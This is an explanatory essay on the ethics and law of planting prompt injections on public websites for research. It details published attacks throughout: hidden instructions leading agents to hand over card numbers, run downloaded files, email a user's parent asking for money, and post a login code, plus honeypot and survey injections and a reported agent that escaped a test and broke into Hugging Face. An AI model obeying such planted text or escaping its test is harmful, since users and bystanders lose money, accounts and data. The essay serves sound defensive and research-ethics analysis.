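# Planting prompt injections on public websites for research: ethics and law

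## What is a planted prompt injection, and why would a researcher use a live site?

A prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow the writer's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. People can type one into a chatbot. An indirect prompt injection is placed in material the system will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The risk is greatest for agents, which are AI systems that browse, click, fill in forms or run tools on a user's behalf. The payload is what the planted text tells the agent to do. It may be as mild as adding an odd word to a summary or as serious as sending the user's card number to a stranger.

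Some researchers have published prompt injections on the open internet to find out which agents follow them. A live placement means publishing an injection, or other test content, where people and agents outside the study can reach it. Those people and the agents acting for them are outsiders. Testing software this way raises questions of ethics and law because outsiders have not agreed to take part and usually do not know that the study exists.

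Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) report in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* that researchers at the company Preamble found the flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2022 and told OpenAI privately, and that a viral post by Riley Goodside brought it to a wider public that September. Their example of an indirect injection is an instruction telling an AI tool to reply only in emojis, written in white text on a white page. The tools of that time could do little more than reply, but today's agents often work inside a user's logged-in accounts.

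A researcher who plants a prompt injection adds to the thousands already on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Site operators had put about 81% of them on their own sites, often to deter data-collecting bots. Google also searched Common Crawl and found pranks, marketing tricks, attempts to keep AI tools away, and a small number of malicious injections that mostly looked like amateur experiments. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

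### How an agent reads a page

An agent is built around a large language model, which produces text by prediction. Ordinary code, called the harness, fetches a page, passes some version of it to the model and carries out the action that the model outputs. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a common design in which the harness numbers every element on the page, the model outputs a command to click a certain number, and the harness clicks that element.

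*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts web agents by the version of the page that the model gets. Claude's and Gemini's computer-use agents work mainly from screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source framework, parses the page's underlying code. Microsoft's AutoGen relies on the accessibility tree, a structured outline of buttons, links and headings that browsers also supply to screen readers.

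All of these routes lose information about where each part of a page came from. A browser keeps track of this and limits what each part can do. Iqbal points out that once the harness has converted the page to text or an image, the model receives an outside company's advertisement in the same form as the site's own checkout button.

The model then receives the user's request and the page's contents together. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this flaw with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the visitor's input as data, which the database will never run as a command. David C says a language model has no equivalent because it only predicts the next fragment of text from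 everything before it. Instructions from the user and instructions from the page therefore compete for control of the agent's next action, as *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) puts it. Developers train models to give the user priority, which reduces the problem, but David C thinks it may never go away entirely.

How often a model follows instructions planted in a page depends heavily on the test. Khodayari and colleagues tried injections from the real web on 13 models that were summarizing pages. Smaller models reading plain text complied in up to 8% of trials, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 captured pages and found that 73.1% got through a conventional agent's planning step. The injections in the first experiment were mostly crude and recycled, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of those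 in the collection. The two experiments also set different tasks and counted success differently, so neither result gives a general rate of compliance.

### Text that people cannot see

About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in places that a browser doesn't display: comments in the page's code, metadata, and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. In other cases, people had put the text in the displayed part of the page and hidden it by matching its colour to the background, shrinking it to almost nothing, or covering it with another element.

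Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the agent reads the page. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a made-up council page about bin collections with six instructions planted in it. The software that turned the page into text for the model ignored styling, so instructions in white lettering, in a block set not to display and in a one-pixel element all came through as normal sentences, as did a visible note to AI assistants. The other two, in a code comment and an image description, did not reach the model. An agent working only from screenshots would probably have seen only the visible note, since its view is close to a person's.

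A researcher who hides the injection from human visitors spares them a confusing message, but also keeps them from noticing it and complaining.

### Where researchers can put it

The simplest place to plant an injection is a domain that the researcher owns. The researcher controls everything on it, including headers and hidden code, keeps the server's logs, and can take the page down at once. But a new domain has few visitors, and agents may distrust it. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the address of their own malicious site, and the attack failed in all ten trials. When the agent reached the site through a Reddit post, it handed over test data such as card numbers in all ten trials. Agents have changed since early 2025, but the result explains why a researcher might want to use a platform that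 agents already trust.

A post or comment on someone else's platform benefits from trust in that platform, but the researcher gives up control of the page. An ordinary user of Reddit or the code-hosting site GitLab can write a post or comment but cannot rearrange the page, create pop-ups or rewrite other people's comments. Users can still hide text. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a 2025 report from the browser company Brave, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib put their instructions behind Reddit's spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader chooses to see it. The platform's owner can delete the post or close the account, and also owns the server logs.

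Editing a shared page, such as a wiki article, is more intrusive than posting a comment. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, distinguish platforms where newcomers can only add to a page from those where they can change existing text. Readers can discount a bad forum comment because it appears under its author's name, but a bad sentence in an encyclopedia article reads as part of the article, and volunteers have to find and remove it.

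### Who is involved, and under what rules

A live placement involves the researcher, the owner and any moderators of the site or platform, the vendor that supplies the agent, the agent's user, the search engines and archives that copy the page, and the people who read it. According to Google, Common Crawl takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each, so a copy of the test page can outlast the original. Software also reads archived copies. Zhang and colleagues, for example, fetched full Reddit threads from an outside archive because Reddit blocks simple automated requests.

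Several sets of rules are relevant to planting prompt injections on live sites. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal anti-hacking statute. Its crimes include accessing a computer without authorization and intentionally damaging one by sending it code or commands. A platform's terms of service are its contract with users. A researcher who breaks them may lose the account and, in some cases, face a lawsuit.

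In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on human subjects. A study of software that is working for a person may or may not count as such research.

Coordinated disclosure is the custom of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing after an agreed or standard delay. Brave told Perplexity about a flaw in its Comet browser on July 25, 2025 and published on August 20. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), which describes an attack on deployed agents, gave vendors ninety days before releasing its materials, and longer where a fix was under way.

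### What a live test can show

Researchers can answer many questions on a replica of a site. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, closed off from real users. An agent in that test can read a malicious post, abandon its task and start deleting a project without harming anyone outside the test.

The *WASP* test begins, however, by sending the agent straight to the page with the injection. On the open web a search engine has to bring it there. Zhang and colleagues wrote this as a product of probabilities. If *E* is the event that the search returns the altered page to the agent, and *M* the event that the agent's report names the product the attacker wants to promote, then

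Pr(*M*) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*M* | *E*).

In a test with one altered page and an open-source research agent called Co-STORM, the search returned the page in 60.6% of runs. The agent named the fictitious product in about half of those, or 30.7% of all runs. For some topics the search almost never returned the page, so the attack failed however persuasive its wording. A replica that skips the search measures only how often the agent names the product once it has the page.

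Zhang and colleagues got these figures without posting anything. They let real searches run and added their text to the results before their own agents received them. This method shows how often a search returns an existing page. But researchers have to publish something to learn whether a search engine would list a new page, or would pick a new comment for the short extract (around 25 words) that some agents read instead of the whole page.

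A replica also lacks moderation. An injection that a moderator removes within minutes is much less dangerous than one that stays up for a year, and researchers can measure how long an injection stays up only on a real platform. Attackers plan around removal. Li and colleagues kept the harmful instructions on their own site and put only a lure and a link on Reddit, partly so that the platform would not detect and ban the posts. Moderators also adapt. After early publicity about the work of Zhang and colleagues, several online communities reported that manipulative posts were targeting them and said they had changed their practices.

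Researchers have the strongest scientific reason to use a live site when they study closed commercial agents that search and fetch pages on the vendor's own servers, because they cannot insert a test page there. Results from open-source agents are a poor substitute because the commercial products differ so much from one another. When Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to two of them, sites such as Reddit and YouTube made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. They could not determine whether the attack would work on either product, because testing it would have required publishing its text, which they considered unethical.

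The argument for using a live site is weaker when the agent runs in a browser on the researcher's own machine. *Voluntary Servitude* tested four browser agents with a self-hosted page that is kept offline.

### Whose agent is reading?

An ordinary live page shows the same text to every visitor, so a payload that works on the researcher's copy of an agent may work just as well on anyone else's.

A site's logs can show which agent product visited, but not reliably who was running it. Kang and colleagues built a live site that recorded request timing, technical details of each connection, and mouse movements. From these records, their software could identify six kinds of agent and tell them from people and older crawlers with 100% accuracy. But two people running the same product, one of whom might be the researcher, would leave much the same traces. Identification also takes time, and an agent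 may have read the injection on its first request, before the site can identify it.

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the site has a record of what the agent did there, but the vendor has the record of which account was using the model, and neither can match the two alone. The paper's example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. The connection emerged only when the two companies brought their investigations together.

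A draft technical standard may help a little. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that automated visitors sign their requests cryptographically so that a site can verify who they are. However, a signature made with a vendor's key would identify only the vendor, not the person using the agent.

Researchers can control who sees an injection on their own domains, for example by serving the test text only to an address they recognize. They can't do this on Reddit or a wiki. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes tests of tools that fetch outside content for agents, where a full test would normally have put the injection somewhere other users might encounter it. The researchers instead placed only a canary in the outside source and kept the injection on their own machine. A canary is a harmless marker string whose reappearance shows that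 a system has read the page.

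## What have researchers put on live sites?

Researchers have published advertisements for cameras that don't exist, a fake cryptocurrency service, false news stories, and Reddit posts that lead shopping agents to a form with a field for a card number. They did this to test their own agents or AI search engines, which are chatbots that search the web and write an answer from the results. But other people's software could also read the text. The effect on an outsider would have depended on how easy the page was to find and what the payload did.

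### Pages on the researchers' own domains

For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put 50 dummy pages on a domain they owned. The pages listed fictitious cameras, books and news. Some also contained a prompt injection meant to make AI search engines favour that page's product. In one example, the injection was in tiny white letters on a white background. The researchers then asked the AI search engines Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend something from the domain.

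Copilot recommended a camera with an injection 2.5 times as often as a comparable camera without one. Injections also raised its recommendation rate for the fictitious cameras from 34.0% to 59.4% when they competed with real products from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, compared with 57.9% for the real ones. In a test with four competing pages, each seller gained by adding an injection, but all of them did worse as more sellers added one. Claude 3 Opus, running on Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several injections at once. Both search engines have changed a great deal since 2024, so these rates are out of date.

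The researchers' main precaution was how they worded their queries. The dummy pages ranked too low to appear when someone asked for a good book to buy, and raising their rank would have pushed fake products into real shoppers' results. The queries therefore told the search engines to look on the researchers' own domain, which also made it easier to compare the same page with and without an injection. The researchers accepted that real users rarely phrase a request that way.

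This restriction applied only to the researchers' own searches. Anyone else could have reached the pages, and Nestaas and colleagues report that the attack also worked with more general queries that did not name the domain. An accidental visit was unlikely because the pages ranked low. The payload was also mild. A stranger might have received a recommendation for a camera that nobody sells, and perhaps missed one for a real camera.

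Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, built three sites under made-up names to keep them out of ordinary searches. They first checked on several search engines that no real person or organization used the names. One site presented a cryptocurrency trading platform that supposedly had more than a million users and 200 partners. Its documentation gave programmers sample code that would send the platform their private API key, a kind of password that lets software act on an account. The researchers asked Perplexity about the platform, using eight language models. All eight reproduced the code and explained where users should put their key.

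The other two sites imitated a phishing attack. The researchers published an "official" site about a fictional species and, roughly three weeks later, a copycat under a nearly identical address. They labelled the copycat official, reversed some of the facts, and added a warning not to trust the original. All eight models treated the copycat as the real source, and six used nothing from the original.

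These sites deceived the models mostly with false claims rather than commands. But the sample code could have caused real trouble for a programmer who ran it. As safeguards, Luo and colleagues put a prominent notice on each site saying that it was for testing only, and they put no working server behind the code. They also made sure that the sites ranked low in search results and appeared only when someone searched for the invented name or the domain.

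The notice was an image, so software that reads only a page's text would have missed it, and the models did pass on the code without any warning. A person who opened the site would have seen the notice, but most users of an AI search engine read the answer and never open the page. A plain-text warning might have reached the models, but it might also have changed the result of the experiment.

The missing server was a better safeguard, because a stranger who ran the code would have tried to send a key to an address with no server. But if the researchers let the domain lapse, a new owner could set up a server there and collect keys from anyone still using the code.

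### False stories that AI search engines repeated

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested false information on a larger scale. A data void is a subject with little or no reliable content on the web, so a single new page can dominate the search results. The team created 56 data voids and published one false page for each.

The researchers created data voids in five ways. Some pages made an invented claim about a recent event, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Others introduced a new term, revived an old one, or gave a familiar idea an unfamiliar name. The rest answered loaded questions, such as why governments were using 5G towers to move people to the countryside.

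Two of the authors wrote 90 ideas, and the others voted on them and discussed them in three one-hour meetings. They dropped a fabricated medical regimen because an outsider might have tried it. They also dropped a claim that an invented aircraft outperformed its competitors, because it could have turned up in searches about real aircraft.

ChatGPT then wrote the pages, each 700 to 1,000 words long, in the style of a professional publication. The team instructed it not to include any disclaimer or hint that the content was fictional. A visitor to one of these pages would therefore have had less help recognizing the content as fiction than a visitor to the sites Luo and colleagues built.

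The team published the pages at three levels of visibility:

- 20 pages went on a domain more than six years old, which Google indexed automatically.
- 21 went on new addresses at GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, and the team submitted them to Google by hand.
- 15 went on new GitHub Pages addresses that the team left for search engines to discover.

Twenty-five days after launch, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions about each topic in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% contained the planted content or a link to it. The rate was 56% for pages on the old domain (101 of 180 answers) and 29% for the new pages that the team had submitted (55 of 189). None of the 135 answers about the remaining pages used or linked to them.

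A page falsely claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers on its topic. Eight of nine answers cited a page about a hair tool that supposedly cured headaches. Across the study, only 26.8% of the answers that cited or repeated planted content included a warning or expressed doubt. Skeptical questions drew more warnings, but the planted content appeared almost as often.

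Guerra and colleagues limited the risk mainly through their choice of content. They used fictional people and organizations, avoided medical advice that someone could act on, and did not promote the pages. They took all the pages offline at the end, but they had configured the sites to admit crawlers from search engines and AI companies, whose copies can outlast the pages. They also turned off the ChatGPT setting that lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations, but that setting does not cover web pages.

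Their ethics statement says that each news-topic page should be tied only to a harmless event, such as a conference or an exhibition, and never to a crisis or a sensitive incident. The page for their eighth topic broke this rule by using news coverage of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, as the setting for a made-up story about the acrylic-nail trade and its wealthy clients. The team acknowledges the exception in a footnote. They wanted to see whether a heavily covered story would affect the result, and chose a nonsensical claim to reduce the risk.

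One of the nine answers on that topic repeated the invented material without a link, so a reader could not have traced the claim to its source. The harm from one absurd claim was probably small, but anyone who read only the ethics statement would have misunderstood what the team had published. Another page presented audits of election technology as a cover for vote manipulation. This resembles existing conspiracy theories, which the team had set out to avoid reinforcing. That page was in the least visible group and appeared in no answers.

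These pages contained no injected instructions, so the 31% does not measure how often AI systems follow planted commands. A search engine that repeats a false claim is still responding to its user's question, but one that follows an injection is serving somebody else's purpose instead. Training a model to resist injections does little to protect it against a false article that looks ordinary.

The findings about how AI search engines find pages apply better to prompt injections. An AI search engine cannot cite or repeat a page it never retrieved, so it must have retrieved the planted page in at least 31% of cases. Injections on the same pages would probably have reached the models too, unless a filter removed them first. The rate applies only to questions that used the planted terms, and most people would never ask those.

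The least visible pages, new ones that nobody had submitted to Google, did not appear in answers within 25 days, even when someone asked about their exact subject. This is useful to a researcher who wants to keep an injection away from outsiders, but an agent could still have reached such a page by following a link, and a crawler could have copied it without affecting the answers.

Researchers disagree about whether publishing false content is acceptable even with these precautions. Zhang and colleagues, who posted nothing, called it "ethically unacceptable", according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

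### Instructions on Reddit

Li and colleagues published instructions for agents to act on. They invented a German refrigerator with AI features, registered a domain for it, and built a convincing product site with detailed specifications, a privacy notice and a credit card form. They got Google to index the site, linked to it in a few Reddit posts, and created a dedicated subreddit (forum) with illustrated advertisements. The most effective posts just said to visit the site, with no images and hardly any reason given.

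The researchers mainly targeted Anthropic's Computer Use agent, which they had given test card details and addresses. The agent disclosed these every time it reached the site through Reddit, but never when the researchers sent it there directly.

The researchers chose an obscure product so that search engines would find their posts without their having to flood busy pages. They decided against a large-scale test because it would have disrupted online communities and affected results for common search terms. They did not save anything visitors entered in the form. The February 2025 version of the paper has no ethics section and no information on whether or when the researchers removed the posts and the site.

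#### What would have happened to a stranger's agent?

A member of the public's agent could have come across one of the posts while searching for a refrigerator with AI features. This was unlikely because the brand was invented and the subreddit was new, but people do shop for smart refrigerators. The post contained an instruction to complete the user's request on the linked site. The instruction was not specific to the researchers' copy of the agent, which followed it every time.

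The site would then have asked for the stranger's details. If the stranger's agent had access to a card number, it might well have entered it and submitted the form. Because the researchers saved nothing, they could not have misused the number later or lost it in a data breach. But the agent would still have given it to an unknown site. A stranger who noticed this in the agent's history could not have known that the site belonged to a university team, and would have had good reason to cancel the card.

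Li and colleagues also do not explain whether the page discarded the form entries in the visitor's browser or sent them to a server that discarded them. This matters because the card number never left the user's computer if the browser discarded it, but a hosting company's logs could have recorded it if it crossed the internet to a server.

The same paper describes two other attacks, and the promise not to save form entries would not have protected anyone from them. In the first, Reddit posts sent agents to a site offering a VPN, a tool that encrypts an internet connection. The researchers made the site look suspicious to see whether an agent would notice. Anthropic's agent downloaded and ran the site's file in all ten trials.

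During the tests the agent ran inside a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. A stranger might not have had that protection. Li and colleagues do not describe what the file did when it ran. Even if it did nothing, someone who found it unexpectedly could have spent hours checking for malware. People also shop for VPNs far more often than for a single made-up refrigerator, yet apart from the general decision to stay off busy pages, the paper mentions no step to keep these posts out of ordinary searches.

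The other attack used the agent to deceive a third person. The planted page contained instructions to email someone in the user's contacts, such as the user's mother. In one version, the email described a stolen wallet and phone and asked for money to be sent to a named payment account. In the other, it asked for the parent's credit card information. Anthropic's agent sent the message in all ten trials, five for each version.

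If a stranger's agent had done the same, the stranger's parent would have received an email asking for money from their child's real address. Deleting the Reddit post afterwards would not have recalled the email. The parent might have sent money to the account named in the message, and would have had no chance to avoid the test, even if they had never used an AI agent.

A login page would have stopped many agents at that time. Anthropic's agent did not start logged in to the user's email, so the researchers assumed for their test that its instructions included the login details. A stranger's copy without those details could not have got past the login page. Another agent, MultiOn, ran as a browser extension and could use an account that was already open, but the company disabled it before the researchers could run the email test. Many agents now work in logged-in browsers, so a researcher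 who repeated the experiment today could not count on a login page to stop them.

Li and colleagues kept their most dangerous material off the live web. They used a synthetic database of more than 10,000 recipes to test whether a planted document could mislead agents that help chemists.

#### The comment used against Comet

In the demonstration by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, a user opens a Reddit post in Perplexity's Comet browser and clicks a button for a summary. The assistant follows instructions hidden in a comment. It looks up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requests a one-time login code, opens the user's Gmail to read the code, and posts the address and code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who has both can take over the Perplexity account.

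If the thread was public, that last step was the most dangerous part of the design. A stranger who asked Comet to summarize the page could have published a login code that any reader of the thread could use until it expired. Li and colleagues could at least discard what came in through their own form, but when a researcher collects data through a public reply, other people may see it first.

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib do not say whether the comment was publicly visible or how long it stayed up. According to their timeline, they found the flaw on July 25, 2025, tested Perplexity's first fix on July 28, and ran a final test on August 13. They may have left one comment up for those 19 days, deleted it after each test, or worked in a private subreddit throughout, and the risk to strangers would have been very different in each case. Even on a public thread, only someone who opened it in Comet and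 asked for a summary would have triggered the attack.

Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes an attack in which the user only has to ask the browser's assistant to visit a website that the attacker owns, where the instructions are in plain view. If a researcher left such a page in public, a stranger could trigger the payload without asking for a summary.

*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, covers similar tests under safer conditions. Perplexity hired the firm to attack Comet before launch, and the firm found four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Few outsiders, if any, could have been using the browser at that stage, whereas Brave's researchers were testing a competitor's product that people had already installed.

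### How the placements compare

| Study | Place | Content | Indexed? | Precautions | Result | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nestaas and colleagues (2024) | Researchers' own domain | 50 dummy pages, some with injections favouring a fictitious product | Yes | Fictitious products; queries limited to the domain; low search rank | Recommendation rate for fake cameras rose from 34.0% to 59.4% | Unknown |
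| Luo and colleagues (2025) | Three self-built sites | Sample code that sends away a private key; a fake "official" site | Yes | Name checks; warning image; no working server; low search rank | All eight models on Perplexity repeated the code and trusted the copycat | Unknown |
| Guerra and colleagues (2026) | One old domain and new GitHub Pages addresses | 56 pages of false claims, with no injections | 41 pages yes; 15 left to chance | Review of topics; fictional people; no promotion | Planted content or a link to it in 31% of 504 answers | Team took all pages offline |
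| Li and colleagues (2025) | Reddit posts, a dedicated subreddit and linked sites | Instructions to enter card data, run a file or email a contact | Refrigerator site yes | Obscure product; no busy pages; no saving of form entries | Card data given up in 10 of 10 trials through Reddit, 0 of 10 directly | Unknown |
| Chaikin and Kaul Sahib (2025) | Reddit comment | Instructions to find and post an email address and login code | Unknown | None described for the comment | Comet posted both in the demonstration | Unknown |

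In the first four studies, outsiders' main protection was that they were unlikely to find the pages. Obscurity takes little effort and probably works well for an invented name. But it conflicts with the usual reason for a live test, which is to learn what happens when ordinary searches bring agents to a page. Guerra and colleagues got their strongest results from the most visible pages and none from the pages they left alone. A researcher who wants a more realistic result must accept a greater chance that outsiders will find the page.

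The precautions also did not always match what the payloads could do. Luo and colleagues put a warning on pages that could not use a stranger's key. Li and colleagues protected card numbers but had no comparable safeguard for the email to a parent. Their other two attacks would have worked with harmless substitutes, namely a file that only displays a notice and a message sent only to an address the researchers own.

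It is hard to tell whether any outsider's agent read these pages. Guerra and colleagues could track crawlers on their old domain but not on GitHub, which hosted 36 of their 56 pages. Li and colleagues report what their own agents did but give no count of other visitors. Neither study reports harm to an outsider, but without fuller visitor records, this is weak evidence that no outsider was harmed.

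## Is it acceptable to aim hidden instructions at strangers' agents on purpose?

In the live tests described so far, a stranger's agent would have read the planted text by accident. Other people want strangers' agents to read the instructions they plant. They run decoy servers to study intruders, conduct surveys meant only for humans, or protect passwords from attackers.

### Decoy servers for AI intruders

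A honeypot is a decoy computer system put online to attract and study attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) added prompt injections to one to find out how many attackers were AI agents. They ran deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses, gave them domain names that looked sensitive, and had them listed on search engines popular with hackers. They put the injections in the login message, the output of common commands and some files.

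The first injection told the agent to run a meaningless command. If the visitor obeyed, a second injection asked for its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the agent. Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies, because their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds and a person needs longer to read and type.

In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight looked like AI agents. One visitor followed the first instruction as fast as a machine would, but did not reveal its system prompt. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and was probably a human following the instructions. Agents are much better at hacking now, so the count is mainly of historical interest.

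More recent decoys can write their own injections. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested honeypots in which a language model imitates a web application and makes up each response. In one version, they told the model to try to get an intruding agent to reveal its provider, instructions, tools and, above all, the organization behind it. These were laboratory tests against the researchers' own hacking agents.

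The attempts often failed and revealed the decoy. Agents identified it in 50% of runs, up from 24% without the extra instruction, and the average number of requests per visit fell from 78.5 to 49.1. The decoys also put injections in their replies to ordinary, harmless test requests, and their average pass rate on those tests fell from 84% to 62%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, it fell from 97% to 23%.

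Asking an agent openly for information can work better than using a prompt injection. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy service that would not open a connection until the visitor filled in a field naming its AI model. Agents gave their true model in 14 of 15 runs. When the researchers replaced the field with a prompt injection asking for the same information, agents gave their true model in none of 30 runs. In all 21 runs that the researchers could fairly assess, the agents recognized the injection as an attack, and in 12 of them they also called the server a trap.

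An operator can make the field unreliable by telling the agent to lie about its model. In a separate test with six models, this instruction cut the share of correct identifications from 95% to 8%. But the agents also had to write short work records to get what they needed, and the writing style of those records alone identified the right model in 77% of the runs where agents were told to lie.

### Hidden questions in surveys

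Researchers who pay people to answer online surveys increasingly receive answers written by AI. Some now add text that a person should not be able to see, which tells an AI system to mention an irrelevant word. They then treat any answer containing that word as suspect.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, hid instructions for agents in white text in a survey on the recruitment platform Prolific. Sixteen participants (1.6%) used the planted word. Only two of the 16 had low scores on reCAPTCHA v3, Google's automatic check for bots. A few participants who passed the hidden question still gave suspicious answers, which were identical and nonsensical.

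Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) later tested the method on agents they controlled. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, they sent nine agent configurations through a survey 40 times each. The survey had three hidden instructions to write about something irrelevant, three to copy out the agent's prompt, and a hidden checkbox.

One of the irrelevant instructions, placed in a box too small to show its text, caught all five configurations built on an open-source browser tool in every run, but none of the four closed commercial agents. The requests for the prompt caught nothing. The checkbox caught seven of the nine configurations in at least half of their runs. The agents had instructions to ignore embedded commands, so agents used by people who delegate surveys less carefully might be easier to catch.

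### Text that makes an attacking agent stop

Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud accounts, uses injections to interrupt attacks. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a decoy that is a fake secret stored alongside real ones. The fake secret contains a short text on a subject that the attacking model is trained to refuse or its provider filters out, such as dangerous biology. When the agent reads it, the owner gets an alert and the agent often refuses to continue.

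Tracebit ran 152 simulated attacks with five models in an Amazon cloud account built for the purpose. Agents gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without the text and 5% with it. The share of runs in which they completed at least one of ten possible attacks fell from 91% to 15%. Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results. Security expert Bruce Schneier notes on his blog that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and that more attackers will use models without them.

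Tracebit goes beyond detection because AI agents can act quickly. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in the company's earlier tests, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and an alert from a decoy gave the defender only about eight minutes' head start.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports tests of a broader set of traps in 773 runs with seven models. Some traps drew the agent into pointless work. One was a fake security report claiming that the real targets were decoys. Another encouraged the agent to describe its access and intentions. With all nine traps in place, agents completed an average of 0.23 objectives per run, down from 2.48. One model worked for 81 minutes instead of 9, and its average bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77.

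### The case for catching them

Someone who sends an agent to break into a server has a weak claim to go unnoticed, much as a burglar cannot reasonably object to an alarm. A survey participant who lets an agent answer has a similarly weak claim if the survey clearly banned AI and the participant agreed to the ban. Rilla and colleagues' 2025 guidance recommends stating the ban at the start and asking participants to confirm that the answers will be their own.

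The instruction can also be nearly harmless, such as one to run a meaningless command on a decoy or mention ice cream in a survey answer. Neither action transfers anyone's money or files.

In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) consider passive decoys acceptable if the operator does not attack third parties, entrap people who would not otherwise have acted, or let intruders use the decoy to reach other systems. Their decoy imitates AI services, sends fixed replies, and cannot open new outbound connections. It gives visiting agents no instructions, though some replies contain a canary.

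They argue that such a decoy burdens no one who isn't already engaged in unauthorized access or automated scanning. This is persuasive for a decoy that only records what visitors do, but less so for one that tries to control them, because automated scanning is often legitimate.

### Who else gets caught?

A decoy like Reworr and Volkov's shows its injection to every visitor to find out who they are, so the instruction has to be acceptable for an innocent visitor too. The comparison with a burglar instead assumes that the owner already knows the visitor is a burglar.

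Some visitors to a decoy are innocent. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in eight weeks, and a substantial share of the addresses belonged to recognized scanning services. Most of these services run ordinary software that would ignore an injection, but a security researcher could send an AI agent to inspect the same server. The Honeyval results add to the concern, because a decoy that puts injections in harmless test traffic cannot be relied on to keep them away from harmless agents.

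Whether hidden instructions are acceptable depends partly on where they are placed. An agent that reads an injection in a command's output has already logged in to someone else's server, which few innocent agents have reason to do. Surveys are harder to judge because some participants use AI only to translate the questions or improve their English, and a browser assistant that reads the whole page could add the planted word to their answers. These participants may have broken the survey's rule, but they did not have AI complete the whole survey.

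Asking an agent for its system prompt creates a privacy problem that asking for its model's name does not. A prompt can contain personal details, business plans or passwords. Rilla and colleagues (2026) report that two of the commercial agents they tested, Browser Use and Manus, let users save personal attributes, which the agents include in every task. A survey researcher who obtained such a prompt could learn far more about a participant than the survey asked. Requests for the system prompt caught no agents in that experiment, so they offer little benefit to justify the risk.

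All of these methods also deceive someone without their consent. A decoy is made to look like a real server, and the injection in the *Say Shibboleth* comparison was written as if it came from the agent's own user. A required field for the model name is less deceptive, although the service behind it is still fake. Survey researchers can at least tell participants that they check for AI use, without revealing how. This might deter some cheating, but Rilla and colleagues warned in 2025 that it can also make honest participants suspicious or self-conscious.

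### People who use screen readers

A screen reader is software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. It works mainly from the page's structure, so it can read text that is tiny, pale or off-screen. Web developers often place text off-screen to give screen-reader users extra information.

A blind participant could therefore hear a survey's hidden instruction as part of the question. If the instruction is to name a favourite flavour of ice cream, the participant may well do so, and the researcher may then discard the answer, refuse payment or report the participant to the platform.

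The survey researchers took steps to protect people. Both papers by Rilla and colleagues describe making hidden text impossible to select or click, so that nobody could copy it by accident. The 2025 guidance also warns that Safari's Reader mode, browser extensions and other accessibility features can reveal the text and cause legitimate participants to be unfairly excluded. It tells researchers to test their surveys in different browsers and display modes.

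But the sample code in that guidance hides the text only visually. Blocking selection and clicks does not stop a screen reader from reading it. The checkbox in the 2026 experiment is a clearer hazard. It was fully transparent, and its label asked respondents to confirm that they had read "this". A screen reader would normally announce it like any other checkbox, and a careful blind participant would have good reason to tick it.

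Neither paper reports how many participants used screen readers. The researchers also did not establish whether the 16 people who wrote the planted word in 2025 had used AI. Their mostly good reCAPTCHA scores do not rule out AI use, because the open-source agents in the later experiment usually passed that check too.

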